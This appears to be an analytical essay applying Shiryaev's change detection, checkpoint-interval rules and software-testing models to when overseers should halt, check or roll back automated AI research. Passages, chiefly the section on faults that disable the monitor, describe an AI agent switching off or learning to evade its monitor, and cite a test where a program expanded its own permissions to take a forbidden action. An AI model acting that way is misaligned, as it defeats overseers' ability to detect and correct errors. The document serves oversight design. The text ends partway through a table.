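*Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) traces the earliest work on this problem to Walter Shewhart, whose factory control charts raise an alarm when the latest measurement falls outside preset limits. These charts ignore earlier measurements, so they are slow to detect small changes. E. S. Page later proposed keeping a running total, called the cumulative sum or CuSum. In the flag example, the total rises by 1.79 (the natural logarithm of 6) for each flag and falls by 0.31 for each day without one. It never goes below zero, so a long period without a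 fault cannot lower it enough to hide a new fault.

Shewhart and Page wanted methods that were easy to use and did not set out to prove that any of them was the best possible. In 1952 M. A. Girshick and Herman Rubin considered a machine that may develop a fault between one item and the next, and calculated the best time for its owner to stop production and repair it. The Soviet mathematician Albert Shiryaev gave the problem its standard form in the early 1960s.

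Let ν be the unknown day on which the fault begins and τ the day on which the manager halts the work. In the notation of Ford, James and Molloy (2019), in *On the Informativeness of Measurements in Shiryaev's Bayesian Quickest Change Detection*, Shiryaev's manager chooses a stopping rule to minimise

J(τ) = P(τ < ν) + c·E[(τ − ν)⁺]

The first term is the probability of a false alarm, a halt ordered before any fault exists. The second is c times the expected detection delay, the number of days the fault runs before the halt. The plus sign means an early halt counts as a delay of zero. The loss from a false alarm is set at 1, so c = 0.01 means a fault does as much harm in 100 undetected days as one needless halt. This c is different from the cost of delay in the earlier worked example, which was the loss from pausing.

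The detection delay runs from the start of the fault, not from the first alert. OpenAI's 30-minute rule limits only the time staff may spend on an alert after the system has detected a concern. In the Australian health portal incident, OpenAI identified the unauthorised access 54 days after it happened.

Shiryaev assumed that if the fault has not started yet, it has the same probability of starting each day, called the hazard rate, ρ. He also assumed that a fault lasts until someone stops the process, that the manager knows how often the monitor flags sound and faulty days, and that, given whether a day is sound or faulty, its reading is independent of earlier readings.

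### Updating the belief

Under these assumptions, the manager needs to remember only her belief p that a fault has already begun. She updates it in two steps each day.

First, she allows for the chance that the fault has started since the last reading, which raises her belief from p to p̃ = p + (1 − p)ρ.

Then she takes account of the new reading through its likelihood ratio L, which is 6 for a flag and 0.74 for a day without one:

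p′ = p̃L / (p̃L + 1 − p̃)

Equivalently, she turns p̃ into odds, multiplies them by L, and turns the result back into a probability.

Suppose the hazard rate is 1% a day and the work is certainly sound at the outset.

| Day | Reading | Belief before the reading | Belief after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Flag | 1.0% | 5.7% |
| 2 | Flag | 6.7% | 30.0% |
| 3 | Flag | 30.7% | 72.6% |
| 4 | No flag | 72.9% | 66.5% |

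After one flag, the manager's probability that a fault has begun is about 6%, because sound days are so much more common at the start that most first flags are false. After three flags in a row, it is 73%. If the monitor goes a long time without a flag, the probability settles at about 2.8%. It never returns to zero, because each day without a flag is only weak evidence that there is no fault, and a fault may have begun that morning.

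### Why a fixed threshold is best

Shiryaev proved that the manager should halt the first time her belief reaches a fixed threshold. Bellman's equation shows why. Written for losses instead of gains, it is

V(p) = min { 1 − p, cp + E[V(p′)] }

If she halts now, she loses 1 with probability 1 − p, the chance that nothing is wrong. If she waits a day, she loses c with probability p and then faces the same choice with a new belief. The loss from halting falls in a straight line to zero as p rises to 1. Veeravalli and Banerjee explain that the loss from waiting is concave, so its curve bends downwards. This curve starts no higher than the line at p = 0 and ends above it at p = 1, so the two cross only once, at the threshold. The threshold is the same every day because the hazard rate is constant, so a belief of 40% on day 10 leads to the same prospects as a belief of 40% on day 200.

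If the manager halts only when the probability of a fault is at least 95%, each halt has at most a 5% chance of being a false alarm. This holds only if her figures for the hazard rate and the monitor are right.

A lower threshold shortens the delay but produces more false alarms. On average, a manager who halts at any flag catches a fault after 3.3 days but halts sound work every 20 days. If she waits for two flags within three days, she takes almost 10 days to catch a fault, and false alarms come about 225 days apart. After a long quiet spell, this second rule is nearly equivalent to a threshold of 50%. By Shiryaev's theorem, no other way of combining the readings detects a fault sooner on average than a threshold rule with the same chance of a false alarm.

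The theorem requires independent readings, but agents' readings probably are not independent. According to *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026), a survey of the field, the test is still close to the best possible for a large class of models with dependent readings, provided that the tolerated chance of a false alarm is very small. The manager still needs to know how the readings depend on each other.

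### How weak monitors lengthen the delay

The delay depends on how well each reading distinguishes faulty days from sound ones. Statisticians measure this by the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio on a faulty day, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D. For the monitor that flags 30% of faulty days and 5% of sound ones, D is 0.32. If it flagged only 10% of faulty days, D would be 0.021, about a sixteenth of that.

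When false alarms are rare, Veeravalli and Banerjee give the expected delay as roughly |log α| / (D + |log(1 − ρ)|), where α is the tolerated probability of a false alarm. The formula underestimates the delay at ordinary values of α, but it predicts well how much the delay grows when the manager tolerates fewer false alarms. In their simulations with a hazard rate of 1% and a clear change in the readings, cutting false alarms from 0.56% to 0.056% lengthened the delay by 4.7 readings, from 13.9 to 18.6. The formula predicts an increase of 4.5.

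Applied to the flag example, it gives these figures:

| Share of faulty days flagged | Extra delay for a tenfold cut in false alarms |
|---|---|
| 30% | 7 days |
| 20% | 15 days |
| 10% | 75 days |
| 5% (same as on sound days) | 229 days |

If a monitor loses two thirds of its power to flag faults, achieving the same reduction adds more than ten times as much delay. This matters especially for subtle faults. In another example, the average reading shifts by a tenth of the readings' usual spread. Someone looking at the chart would not see the change, and Shiryaev's test took about 500 readings after the shift to reach a threshold of 80%.

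### The case for scheduled halts

The monitor in the last row of the table gives no information, because it flags sound and faulty days equally often. The manager's belief that the fault has begun still rises, because the fault has had more time to begin. After n days this belief is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which reaches 50% on day 69. Ford and colleagues note that with such a monitor, Shiryaev's rule amounts to stopping on a fixed date.

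The best day to halt depends on c, the harm done by each day of undetected fault. Waiting one more day helps the manager only if no fault has begun yet and one begins before she halts the next day, so the expected gain is 0.01(1 − p). If a fault is already present, waiting loses her c, so the expected loss is cp. She should halt once the expected loss reaches the expected gain. If c is 0.01, this happens when p reaches 50%, on day 69. If c is 0.1, it happens when p reaches 9%, on day 10.

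This is the argument for halting a research program on a schedule even when nothing looks wrong, and it is also a reason to halt again after a review finds nothing. Suppose the manager halts when she believes there is a 50% chance that a serious error has occurred, and reviewers who would catch half of all serious errors find none. Her belief falls only to 33%, and if she resumes, it returns to 50% after 29 days, rather than the 69 it would take from zero. Her belief would fall to zero only if the review were certain to find any existing fault.

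A useful monitor justifies a threshold above 50% at the same c. Another day's reading might lower the manager's belief that a fault has begun and save her a needless halt, so waiting is worth more than it would be without the monitor.

All these dates depend on the hazard rate, which nobody has measured for automated research. Belief that the fault has begun would reach 50% after about 693 days at a rate of 0.1% a day, but after about 14 days at 5% a day. *On robust stopping times for detecting changes in distribution* (2018) makes the general objection that the best rule depends on a rate that is "hardly known in practice". One response is to let the assumed rate shrink towards zero, which leads to the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure. Another is to use Page's CuSum and judge it by its worst-case delay over all possible start times. Gary Lorden showed in 1971 that CuSum is nearly the best rule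 by that standard when false alarms are rare, and George Moustakides later proved that it is exactly the best. Neither response helps a company whose monitor is useless, because the company's only reason to halt is the assumed rate.

A wrong rate does most damage when the monitor is weak. Ford and colleagues showed that below a certain level of information, the manager's belief in a fault can climb towards certainty while the process is still sound. They simulated 1,000 runs of 5,000 fault-free readings, using a test that assumed a 5% chance of a fault at each reading. Once the change the test was looking for was smaller than 0.32 of the usual spread, the test suddenly began to indicate, wrongly, that a fault had almost certainly occurred. In the flag example, this would happen if the monitor flagged fewer than about 8.7% of faulty days. The simulation is a harsh test, because 5,000 sound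 readings in a row are practically impossible if the 5% is correct. But a manager whose assumed rate is much too high is in that position, and she would take her growing belief as evidence of a fault when most of the increase came from the rate she had assumed.

### When the fault disables the monitor

The analysis so far assumes that the monitor's flag rates stay the same whatever goes wrong. But an AI agent might switch off its monitor or learn which behaviour the monitor misses. If the monitor is another AI model with similar training, it may also have the same flaw as the agent.

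Suppose the fault disables the monitor without the manager knowing. She keeps counting each day without a flag as evidence that the work is sound, so her estimate of the probability that a fault has begun settles at 2.8% and she never halts. A manager who knew the monitor was useless would have halted on day 69, so trusting a disabled monitor is worse than having none.

She can protect herself by treating faults that the monitor would miss as a separate risk. If one fault in five disables the monitor, such faults begin at a rate of 0.2% a day, and no number of quiet days lowers her belief that one has begun. With c = 0.01, the scheduled halt should come after roughly 91 days. A monitor that detects four faults in five therefore postpones the scheduled halt by only about three weeks compared with a useless one. The delay is short because rarer faults, though they take longer to accumulate,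 make a halt worthwhile at a lower belief, 17% instead of 50%.

According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, OpenAI has dealt with one form of the problem: its system for stopping workloads blocks all requests to the company's models if the system itself fails or someone interferes with it. This does not help if a monitor keeps running and falsely reports that all is well.

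### Errors that make further errors likelier

In Shiryaev's model, a fault begins once and then stays the same. Errors by AI agents often build on each other, and a person can take over for a time and later hand the work back. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) studies this situation.

Yan and colleagues give an example from a coding agent working on Microsoft's Azure software. About five minutes into the session, the agent tried to read a script at the wrong location, although an earlier search had shown the right one. Three minutes later, it reported that a setup step was missing, although it had already seen the code for that step. They call the first mistake an action error, meaning an invalid action, and the second a state error, meaning a false claim about the project.

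They describe such sequences with a Hawkes process, a model in which each event temporarily raises the chance of more events, as an earthquake does with aftershocks. In its simplest form, the rate of errors at time t is

λ(t) = μ + Σ φ(t − s)

where μ is a constant background rate and the sum runs over the times s of all past errors. The function φ gives the extra risk that an error still causes after a delay, and it shrinks as the error recedes into the past. The full model has two kinds of error, and each can raise the rate of both.

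To find out whether past errors help predict new ones, the team fitted the model to part of each of two datasets and tested it on the rest. They compared it with a model that had the same background information but ignored past errors.

The first dataset, AgentLogs, records coding agents on GitHub. The team used 163 sessions from five software projects, containing 50 action errors and 111 state errors, and held back 78 sessions with 52 errors for the test. Using history improved the prediction of when errors would occur by 10.0 nats (units of log-likelihood), with a 90% interval of 3.0 to 17.6. The model with memory therefore gave the observed timing a likelihood about 21% higher per error. When the model also had to predict the type of error, the gain was 15.3 nats.

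The second, ODCV-Bench, tests agents as they pursue a goal under conflicting constraints. It has 950 runs by 12 AI models, with 9,017 scorable decisions and 270 failures, such as calling a tool without a required input. Here the gain was 4.2 nats per 1,000 decisions, with a 90% interval of 1.9 to 7.0.

The evidence from AgentLogs is weaker than the intervals suggest. Only 23 of the 52 test errors came after another error in the same session, so the history contained no earlier error for the other 29. On an earlier, smaller test set of 26 sessions, the gains were positive but the 95% intervals included zero, and the team had explored the data before enlarging the test set. One of the five projects showed no gain. Errors may also cluster because some tasks are hard, without any error causing the next. Yan and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and call the analysis exploratory.

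### When to take back control

A cluster of errors is a warning whatever its cause, and the second half of the study covers how a supervisor should respond. The AI can work alone, which is cheap, or a person can direct the work with the AI's help, which costs more but allows checking. The supervisor chooses how much effort to put into checking and how urgently to switch between these two modes. She aims to maximize the project's quality minus its running costs, handover fees and a penalty for instability.

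In Shiryaev's model, checking only informs the manager. In this model, it also weakens the spread of errors, and at maximum effort past errors add nothing to the error rate, which falls to its background level. So it may make sense for a person to keep control after a cluster of errors even when the project looks healthy again, and to give it back after a quiet period, once the effect of the old errors has faded.

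The team trained a policy for this by reinforcement learning in a simulated project. They gave it 40 numbers summarising the past errors of each type over different time spans, but not the true error rates. They compared it with alternatives on 4,096 simulated projects from each starting point. Higher scores are better, and scores are negative because the expenses and penalties exceed the benefits.

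| Policy | AI in control at the start | Person in control at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate best policy with full information | −93.3 | −94.2 |
| Learned policy with memory of past errors | −93.6 | −94.7 |
| Learned policy without that memory | −95.0 | −97.2 |
| AI in control throughout | −98.1 | Not applicable |
| Person in control throughout | Not applicable | −96.0 |

The learned policy with memory beat both fixed arrangements and came close to the best policy. Without memory, switching was worse than leaving a person in charge throughout, so the option to hand over control hurt performance when the policy misread the signs. The benefit of memory depended on the training method, since the same memory did not improve policies trained with two other common algorithms.

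In the simulations, at baseline settings, a person held control for 46% of the time in projects that the AI started. This share fell to 0.9% when errors had half the baseline power to cause more errors, and rose to 74% when they had one and a half times the baseline power. Raising the fixed expense of human control from 75% to 125% of baseline cut the person's share from 76% to 14%. It also raised the average number of errors per project from 5.1 to 6.2, and the share of projects with a burst of errors from 37% to 57%. Higher handover fees tended to keep a project with whoever had started it.

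These figures come from a simulator that the team built so that checking works, so a company cannot use them to decide how often people should step in. The model also switches control at a random moment, and the supervisor can influence when the switch is likely to happen but cannot set the exact time. The team says that critical incidents may need an immediate override outside the model.

For hidden errors, the most important assumption is that the supervisor sees each error promptly. Reviewers of the AgentLogs data dated errors to the moment they happened, but a real supervisor would sometimes have had to act before there was evidence of an error. Yan and colleagues say that delays could let errors accumulate before the supervisor takes over, and could make it worthwhile to keep a person in charge for longer, but they leave this for future work. If errors stay hidden, the learned policy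 is like the manager with a silenced monitor. It receives an empty record, treats the period as quiet and moves closer to returning control to the AI while the errors spread.

### How often to check a long task

Some errors become visible only when someone looks, so someone must decide how often to look. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) examines this question for agents that carry out everyday computer tasks in many steps. Most such agents let users review their steps, but run from start to finish without pausing for users to confirm that the work so far is correct.

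In an initial study, eight people used existing agents on five tasks each, such as planning a trip or turning scanned invoices into a spreadsheet. Seven of the eight disliked checking the agent's work only at the end. Most people checked whether the result was right, went back through the steps to find the first mistake, corrected it, and waited while the agent redid the rest. In five of the 40 trials, participants failed to identify an error, sometimes because it was unclear whether the agent's choice was wrong and sometimes because they expected the agent to correct itself later.

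The team turned this pattern into a scheduling model. Each step has its own probability of success, and once one step is wrong, so is everything after it. Every check takes some of the user's time. If the result is wrong, the user also spends time inspecting the steps since the last check, and the agent has to redo the work from the first mistake. The model works backwards from the last step, as with Bellman's equation, to find the checkpoints that minimise the expected total time. In an example with five steps, whose chances of success are 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85%, a user who has verified the first step should check again after the second, third and fifth.

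The main experiment had 48 participants supervise a simulated agent that shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game. The tasks had 8, 12 and 16 steps. The checkpoints were based on success rates per step of 87.5%, 91% and 93%, which give an agent about a one in three chance of finishing each task without an error. Each participant did every kind of task twice, once with the model's checkpoints and once with a single check at the end, and errors appeared at controlled points.

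Checkpoints cut the average time per task by 13.54%, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds. The reduction was 17% for shopping, 7% for image editing and 16% for the game. Participants spent more time on checks, but 17% less on diagnosis and 22% less on redoing work. Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred the checkpoints and seven preferred a single check at the end.

The benefit depended heavily on when the error occurred. Checkpoints cut the time by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle. They added 4.5% when it came late, because the final check would have caught the error almost as soon. In Shiryaev's terms, the detection delay is longest when the error comes early and the only check is at the end, and every step taken during that delay is wasted.

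The experiment compared the schedule only with a check at the end, so it does not show that the model's timing is better than a simple rule such as checking every third step. The team tested other strategies only in simulation. Six of each participant's seven trials contained an error, a far higher rate than a trusted program would have, which gave participants good reason to look carefully. The model also accounts only for time. A wrong email or a deleted file does harm that redoing the step cannot repair, and Zhou and colleagues suggest compulsory checks before such actions, whatever the agent's success rate.

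The schedule also assumes that checks catch every error. Once a user confirms a step, the model treats all earlier steps as correct. If a check misses an error, as happened in the first study, the agent may build on it, and a user who later notices the problem will go back only as far as the last check.

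## Returning to an earlier checkpoint when errors stay hidden

Once a manager knows that something has gone wrong, she has to decide which earlier state of the work to return to. The state at the last check is safe only if that check missed nothing. Engineers who run long calculations on supercomputers have studied this choice for decades, because machines with many parts fail often. *Coping with silent errors in HPC applications* (Aupy, Benoit and colleagues, 2017), a paper on high-performance computing, points out that if each of 100,000 computers in a system fails once a century on average, the system has a failure about every nine hours. A system ten times larger has one every 52 minutes, and many calculations run for days.

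### Young's rule for crashes

To avoid starting again after each crash, computer programs save checkpoints at regular intervals. John W. Young calculated the best interval in *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval* (1974).

Let C be the time needed to save a checkpoint, M the average time between crashes, and T the amount of work done between checkpoints. Saving adds a fraction C/T to the running time. A crash comes on average halfway through an interval, so it destroys T/2 of work once every M, which adds a fraction T/(2M). The total overhead is

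C/T + T/(2M)

Longer intervals reduce the time spent saving but increase the work lost in each crash. The sum is smallest when the two parts are equal, which gives Young's rule:

T = √(2CM)

Young applied his rule for spacing checkpoints to an IBM computer that failed every 14.7 hours on average and took 15 seconds to save a checkpoint. The rule sets a checkpoint every 21 minutes, which results in an overhead of about 2.4%, half from saving and half from repeating lost work. According to *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024), researchers and practitioners have used the rule for fifty years.

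Young treated crashes as random, but he noted that real failures often come in bunches, because a repair that seems to have worked may not have removed the cause.

### A rule for silent errors

Young also assumed that someone notices a failure as soon as it happens. But a cosmic ray or an overheated chip can change a number in memory without stopping the calculation, which engineers call silent data corruption. By the time anyone notices, the program may have saved the damaged state as a checkpoint, and returning to that checkpoint would restore the error.

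The simplest protection is to verify the work just before saving it. If the verification finds an error, the program returns to the previous checkpoint, which passed its own verification.

Let A be the time needed to verify and save together, and let M now be the average time between silent errors. Verifying and saving adds A/T to the running time. An error stays hidden until the verification at the end of the interval, so the program must repeat the whole interval and not just half of it. This adds T/M. The overhead is therefore A/T + T/M, which is smallest when

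T = √(AM)

and at that interval it equals 2√(A/M).

Suppose that an automated research program develops a serious error once every 100 days on average, and that reviewing the work and saving a checkpoint takes one day. The manager should then check every 10 days. Checking adds 10% to the running time and repeating spoiled work adds another 10%, for an overhead of about 20%. The formula leaves out small terms, such as the time lost to new errors during the repeated work, which raise the overhead to about 21%.

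If the same errors were visible at once, Young's rule would give a checkpoint every 14 days and an overhead of 14%.

| Days between checks | Checking and saving | Repeating spoiled work | Total overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 2% | 52% |
| 5 | 20% | 5% | 25% |
| 10 | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| 20 | 5% | 20% | 25% |
| 50 | 2% | 50% | 52% |

A manager who checks twice or half as often as she should loses only five percentage points. Since the best interval depends on the square root of M, she would have to misjudge the error rate by a factor of four to be that far off. This is reassuring for automated research, where the rate is unknown. The date of a scheduled halt in Shiryaev's problem was much more sensitive to the error rate.

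If faster agents produce errors four times as often and a review still takes a day, the best interval between reviews falls to 5 days and the overhead rises to 40%.

Aupy and colleagues show that when saving is slow and verification is quick, the program should verify several times between checkpoints to find errors sooner. If the one day in the example is split into 0.9 days for saving and 0.1 days for verification, the best pattern is three verifications per checkpoint, with an overhead of about 18%.

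In software research, copying a codebase usually takes moments while reviewing it may take weeks, so it makes sense to save many checkpoints between reviews and search them once a review finds an error. Checking the middle checkpoint shows which half of the period the error began in, and repeating this on the remaining half finds the right interval among 32 in five checks. Programmers use the same method to find the change that broke a program. The checks are practical because the reviewers already know which error they are looking for, which makes each check easier than a general review.

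### Checks that miss errors

The rule for silent errors requires a verification that catches all of them. Tremodeux, Agullo and colleagues (2025) assume such a verification in *Fault-tolerant numerical iterative algorithms at scale* but acknowledge that this may be unrealistic.

Specialists describe an imperfect check by its recall, the share of errors it catches (called review power, d, in the earlier examples), and its precision, the share of its alarms that are real. *Coping with Recall and Precision of Soft Error Detectors* (Bautista-Gomez, Benoit and colleagues, 2016) cites a detector that compares each value with its neighbours, catching about half of all errors and raising almost no false alarms.

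One method is to run a full verification before every checkpoint and calculate which faster checks to add in between. The best check to add has the highest ratio of accuracy to running time, where a check with recall r (the fraction of errors it catches) has an accuracy of r/(2 − r). A check that catches half of all errors has an accuracy of one third, compared with 1 for a perfect check, so it is the better choice if it takes less than a third of the time.

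They also proved that checks that raise false alarms are of little use for this purpose. In their model every alarm leads to a rollback, so a false alarm destroys good work. A pause keeps the work, so an alarm from a noisy monitor can justify a pause even when it would not justify a rollback.

If no check is perfect, keeping only one checkpoint is not enough. *Partial Detectors Versus Replication To Cope With Silent Errors* (Benoit, Herault and colleagues, 2025) considers errors that grow until a check can detect them, within a known maximum time. Suppose this limit is ten days, counting the day of the error, and a team checks its work and saves a checkpoint every nine days. If the check on day 18 finds nothing, the checkpoint from day 9 is free of errors, because any error made by then would now be detectable. The checkpoint from day 18 may still contain an error made on day 17. If the check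 on day 27 finds an error, the team must therefore return to the day 9 checkpoint and repeat 18 days of work.

If an error can stay hidden for longer than the assumed time limit, the team may mistake a corrupted checkpoint for a clean one and delete the last clean one. Nobody has established such a limit for errors in research.

The only general alternative is replication, which means doing the work twice and, if the results differ, repeating it until two agree. This at least doubles the computing but requires no knowledge of what an error looks like. It fails when two errors produce the same wrong result, which rarely happens with random hardware faults but may well happen with two AI agents built on the same model.

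### How many checkpoints to keep

In an earlier paper, *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013), Aupy, Benoit and colleagues examined a system without verification, in which errors are detected after a random delay. They found that if the system keeps every checkpoint and the engineers can tell when the error began, the delay does not change how often to save, because it adds the same wasted time per error whatever the interval. Young's rule therefore still gives the best interval.

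But a checkpoint of a large calculation can fill hundreds of terabytes, so most systems keep only a few. If the error is older than all of them, the calculation must restart from the beginning. The team worked out this risk for a ten-day calculation on 100,000 components, with three stored checkpoints and an average detection delay of about 18 minutes.

| Time to save | Interval | Computing time wasted | Risk of having to start again |
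|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | About 100 minutes | 23.45% | 1 in 2,617 |
| 1 minute | Under 35 minutes | 9.55% | About 1 in 2 |
| 1 minute | About 111 minutes | 15% | 1 in 10,000 |

Faster saving made the system more fragile because it shortened the best interval by Young's rule. The three checkpoints then covered less than two hours of history instead of five, while errors took just as long to appear. Engineers could restore safety by saving less often than the rule recommends. A company that saves its models more often but keeps the same number of checkpoints runs the same risk.

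The calculation also shows why storage is not enough. Unlimited storage would preserve a clean checkpoint, but nobody could identify it without a check.

### Silent corruption in AI training

Large AI training runs are exposed to the same hardware faults. According to *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), the corruption observed in these runs usually comes from latent defects, which produce wrong results only under certain conditions or after enough stress. The training loss, the standard measure of how well a model is learning, can stay similar while the model's parameters drift from their correct values, so an engineer who watches only the loss can miss the corruption.

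Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, found that some faults cause brief spikes in the loss and others cause lasting changes in the parameters. They built a detector for harmful updates and repeat the latest training step when it finds one. This reduced the damage in models with 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters. The method goes back only one step, so it depends on detecting the error almost at once.

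In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) injected faults into two models with about a billion parameters or fewer. The effect of a fault in the forward pass, when the model processes its input, depended heavily on where it struck. Faults in the part that determines which words the model attends to had lasting effects. The team protected mainly the vulnerable operations, which kept training close to normal and added 1.65% to 6.76% to the running time. That is far below the 20% in the research example, partly because the team knew which operations to protect. Frontier models are much larger, so these figures may not apply to them.

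A defective chip also breaks the square-root rules' assumption that errors occur independently. Repeating the work on the same chip may reproduce the error, so engineers have to replace the chip as well as return to a checkpoint. Likewise, if the fault lies in the AI model doing the research, rolling back the research and rerunning it with the same model may reproduce the error.

### How far to go back

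Suppose that reviewers have found a serious fault in a research program but do not know when it began. The probability that it is older than the k-th last checkpoint is 0.5ᵏ, so it is 50% for the latest checkpoint, 25% for the one before, and so on. Repeating one interval of work costs 10, and leaving the fault in place costs 200. If the manager goes back k intervals, her expected loss is

10k + 200 × 0.5ᵏ

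| Intervals back | Repeating work | Expected loss from a remaining fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 110 |
| 2 | 20 | 50 | 70 |
| 3 | 30 | 25 | 55 |
| 4 | 40 | 12.5 | 52.5 |
| 5 | 50 | 6.3 | 56.3 |

She should go back four intervals. The fourth reduces the expected damage by 12.5 and costs 10, whereas a fifth would reduce it by only 6.25. Doubling the damage from a remaining fault to 400 would justify only one more interval.

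The result depends much more on how long faults stay hidden. If the probability falls by only a fifth with each interval, to 0.8ᵏ after k intervals, the best choice is to go back seven intervals, and the expected loss more than doubles to 112. If it falls by only 4%, going back one interval avoids an expected loss of 8 but costs 10, so no rollback is worthwhile. The manager would then do better to find out when the fault began, or to restart from a point that certainly predates it. OpenAI's plan to return GPT-6.1 Astra to its base model resembles the second option, since it discards all the reinforcement learning.

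Checking checkpoints for the fault can greatly reduce the expected loss. Suppose each check costs 2 and shows for certain whether a checkpoint contains the fault, and reviewers work backwards from the latest checkpoint. On average they need two checks and the manager repeats two intervals, so the expected loss is 24, compared with 52.5 without checking. Checking would still be slightly better at 16 per check, which is more than it costs to repeat an interval.

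The example also shows what older checkpoints are worth. A manager who had kept only the last two could go back no further than two intervals, for an expected loss of 70. Keeping four would reduce that expected loss by 17.5 each time she found a fault. If she finds a fault once in ten intervals, the two extra checkpoints are worth up to 1.75 per interval, or about a sixth of the cost of repeating an interval. She must also keep the data, tools and software versions that the old state needs to run, which often costs more than storing the files.

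When storage is limited, it may be better to spread the checkpoints out. With the more persistent faults, keeping the last three checkpoints allows a return of at most three intervals, and the expected loss is 132. If one of the three is instead seven intervals old, the expected loss falls to 112. Aupy and colleagues suggested later research on keeping some older checkpoints.

### The newest checkpoint may be the wrong one

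AI agents raise a further difficulty because they can save work that has already failed a check. Zhang and Liu's *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent editing a document. Checkpoint A holds an approved version, and checkpoint B holds a later experiment that failed a required check. If a tool then breaks down, restoring the newest checkpoint returns the agent to B, while starting from scratch discards the approved work in A. The system should restore A if the approval is still valid.

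Zhang and Liu distinguish the latest saved state from the latest state that current evidence supports. They also require permission for the next action, so a system may have to refuse to continue even from a good checkpoint. For instance, if a tool call may already have changed something outside the system, repeating the call could make the change twice.

They tested this with simple programs and fixed rules, comparing their system with a simpler one that always restored the newest checkpoint. In 12 scenarios the newest checkpoint was also an approved one, and both systems chose correctly. In four others the newest had been rejected, and only the simpler system restored it, which it did every time. Yet both systems finished all four of these scenarios with a document or table that passed the final check, because later steps repaired the fault.

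Another experiment used documents written by a language model and real files on disk. In all 20 matched pairs, the simpler system started from the rejected version and the new system started from the approved one. Again, every final document passed.

The starting point may still matter when the final result looks good, because the final check looked only for a known fault, such as a missing phrase or heading. Such a check would miss a hidden error in research, so the history of the work may be the only warning. The experiments do not measure how often this happens, because the researchers chose the faults and supplied the rules for recognising them.

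Restoring any recent checkpoint saved a lot of work. When a failure came at the eighth step, starting again wasted eight attempts, while restoring a checkpoint wasted one. The new system had no advantage in these tests because both methods chose the same checkpoint.

The researchers also tested whether a system would stop when it should. Of 36 runs, 12 required it to continue and 24 required it to refuse because either the approvals had expired or an outside effect was unresolved. It decided correctly every time. In a separate test, an altered program expanded its own permissions and carried out a forbidden action. The system detected this only when it compared the records with a copy of the rules that the program could not reach, and by then the action had taken effect.

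Zhang and Liu say the perfect scores show agreement with the rules they supplied, not how reliable such a system would be in practice. They did not measure the overhead of the extra checks or compare their system with more sophisticated checkpoint managers. A company would also need good rules for deciding which approvals still count, and the study does not show how to find them.

### What a rollback cannot undo

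Restoring a checkpoint returns a calculation exactly to its earlier state, but it doesn't undo a research program's effects outside its files. Reviewers remember the program's conclusions, managers plan around them, and other teams build on them. Published papers keep circulating, and agents may have copied a result into notes or training data that the checkpoint does not cover.

Suppose that half of the damage in the example, 100 out of 200, has already spread in this way. The expected loss is then 100 + 10k + 100 × 0.5ᵏ. The best rollback is three intervals instead of four, and the expected loss is 142.5 instead of 52.5. Going back further would not help, because most of the remaining loss comes from damage that no rollback can undo. The manager would do better to trace and correct the copies, which requires records of who used each result.

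Zhang and Liu keep their record of an agent's actions outside the state that a rollback restores, so that going back does not erase it. A research program needs to do the same with its logs. If it rolled them back along with its files, nobody could find out afterwards where the faulty result had been used.

People who remember which approaches failed do not have to rediscover everything, so repeating an interval might add 5 to the loss instead of 10. It would then be best to go back five intervals, with an expected loss of about 31 if nothing had spread. But people may also remember the wrong conclusion and judge the new work by it. Reviewers who had not seen the discarded results would be less likely to do so.

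A manager can also limit the damage by delaying the release of results. In the nine-day schedule, a team could hold back each result until a later check had cleared the checkpoint containing it, a wait of 9 to 17 days. If this prevented all the spread in the example, it would save 90 per fault. With one fault every ten intervals, the delay would be worthwhile if it cost less than 9 per interval.

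## How long to keep looking for errors: the software testing case

A manager who pauses a research program to look for errors must also decide how long to look. Software companies face this decision before every release. Another week of testing lets them find faults while repairs are cheap, but it delays the product, and testers usually find fewer new faults each week because fewer remain.

### The Goel-Okumoto model

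Goel and Okumoto (1979), in *Time-Dependent Error-Detection Rate Model for Software Reliability and Other Performance Measures*, gave this slowdown a simple mathematical form. They assumed that testers find errors at a rate proportional to the number that remain. If the program starts with a errors, the expected number found by day T is

m(T) = a(1 − e^(−bT))

The parameter b is the rate at which testing finds errors. When b is small, it is roughly the chance that a day's testing reveals any particular error. With a = 40 and b = 0.1, testers can expect to find about 4 errors on the first day, 25 by day 10 and 35 by day 20. The expected number remaining halves about every seven days.

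The same equation gives review power after T days as d = 1 − e^(−bT), so a 23-day review has a power of 90% if b is 0.1, but only 21% if b is 0.01.

### The best length of a pause

In 1980 Okumoto and Goel added costs to the model and calculated when testing should end. Let s be the saving when reviewers find an error during the pause, before later work builds on it, and let c be the cost of each day of delay. A pause of T days then has an expected net benefit of

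s·a(1 − e^(−bT)) − cT

The errors that reviewers can expect to find on the next day are worth about s·a·b·e^(−bT), which falls as the pause goes on. The manager should resume when this value has dropped to c, the cost of the day. Solving for T gives

T = (1/b) ln(abs/c)

If abs is no greater than c, even the first day of review is worth less than it costs, so she should not pause.

Suppose there are 40 errors, finding each one early saves 50, each day of delay costs 20, and b is 0.1. Review is worth 200 a day at the start, ten times its cost, and the best pause is 10 × ln 10, or about 23 days. By then reviewers have found about 36 errors and are finding 0.4 a day, so the next error would take two and a half days to find. That delay would cost 50, as much as finding the error would save. The manager resumes, even though she expects about 4 errors to remain.

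The threshold of 0.4 errors a day is c/s, so she can apply it without knowing a or b. This rule depends on what the review finds, whereas most of the laboratories' restart conditions in 2026 were lists of safeguards to build.

The best pause changes in an unexpected way with the speed of review:

| Rate of finding errors, b | Best pause | Errors left | Total loss from delay and remaining errors |
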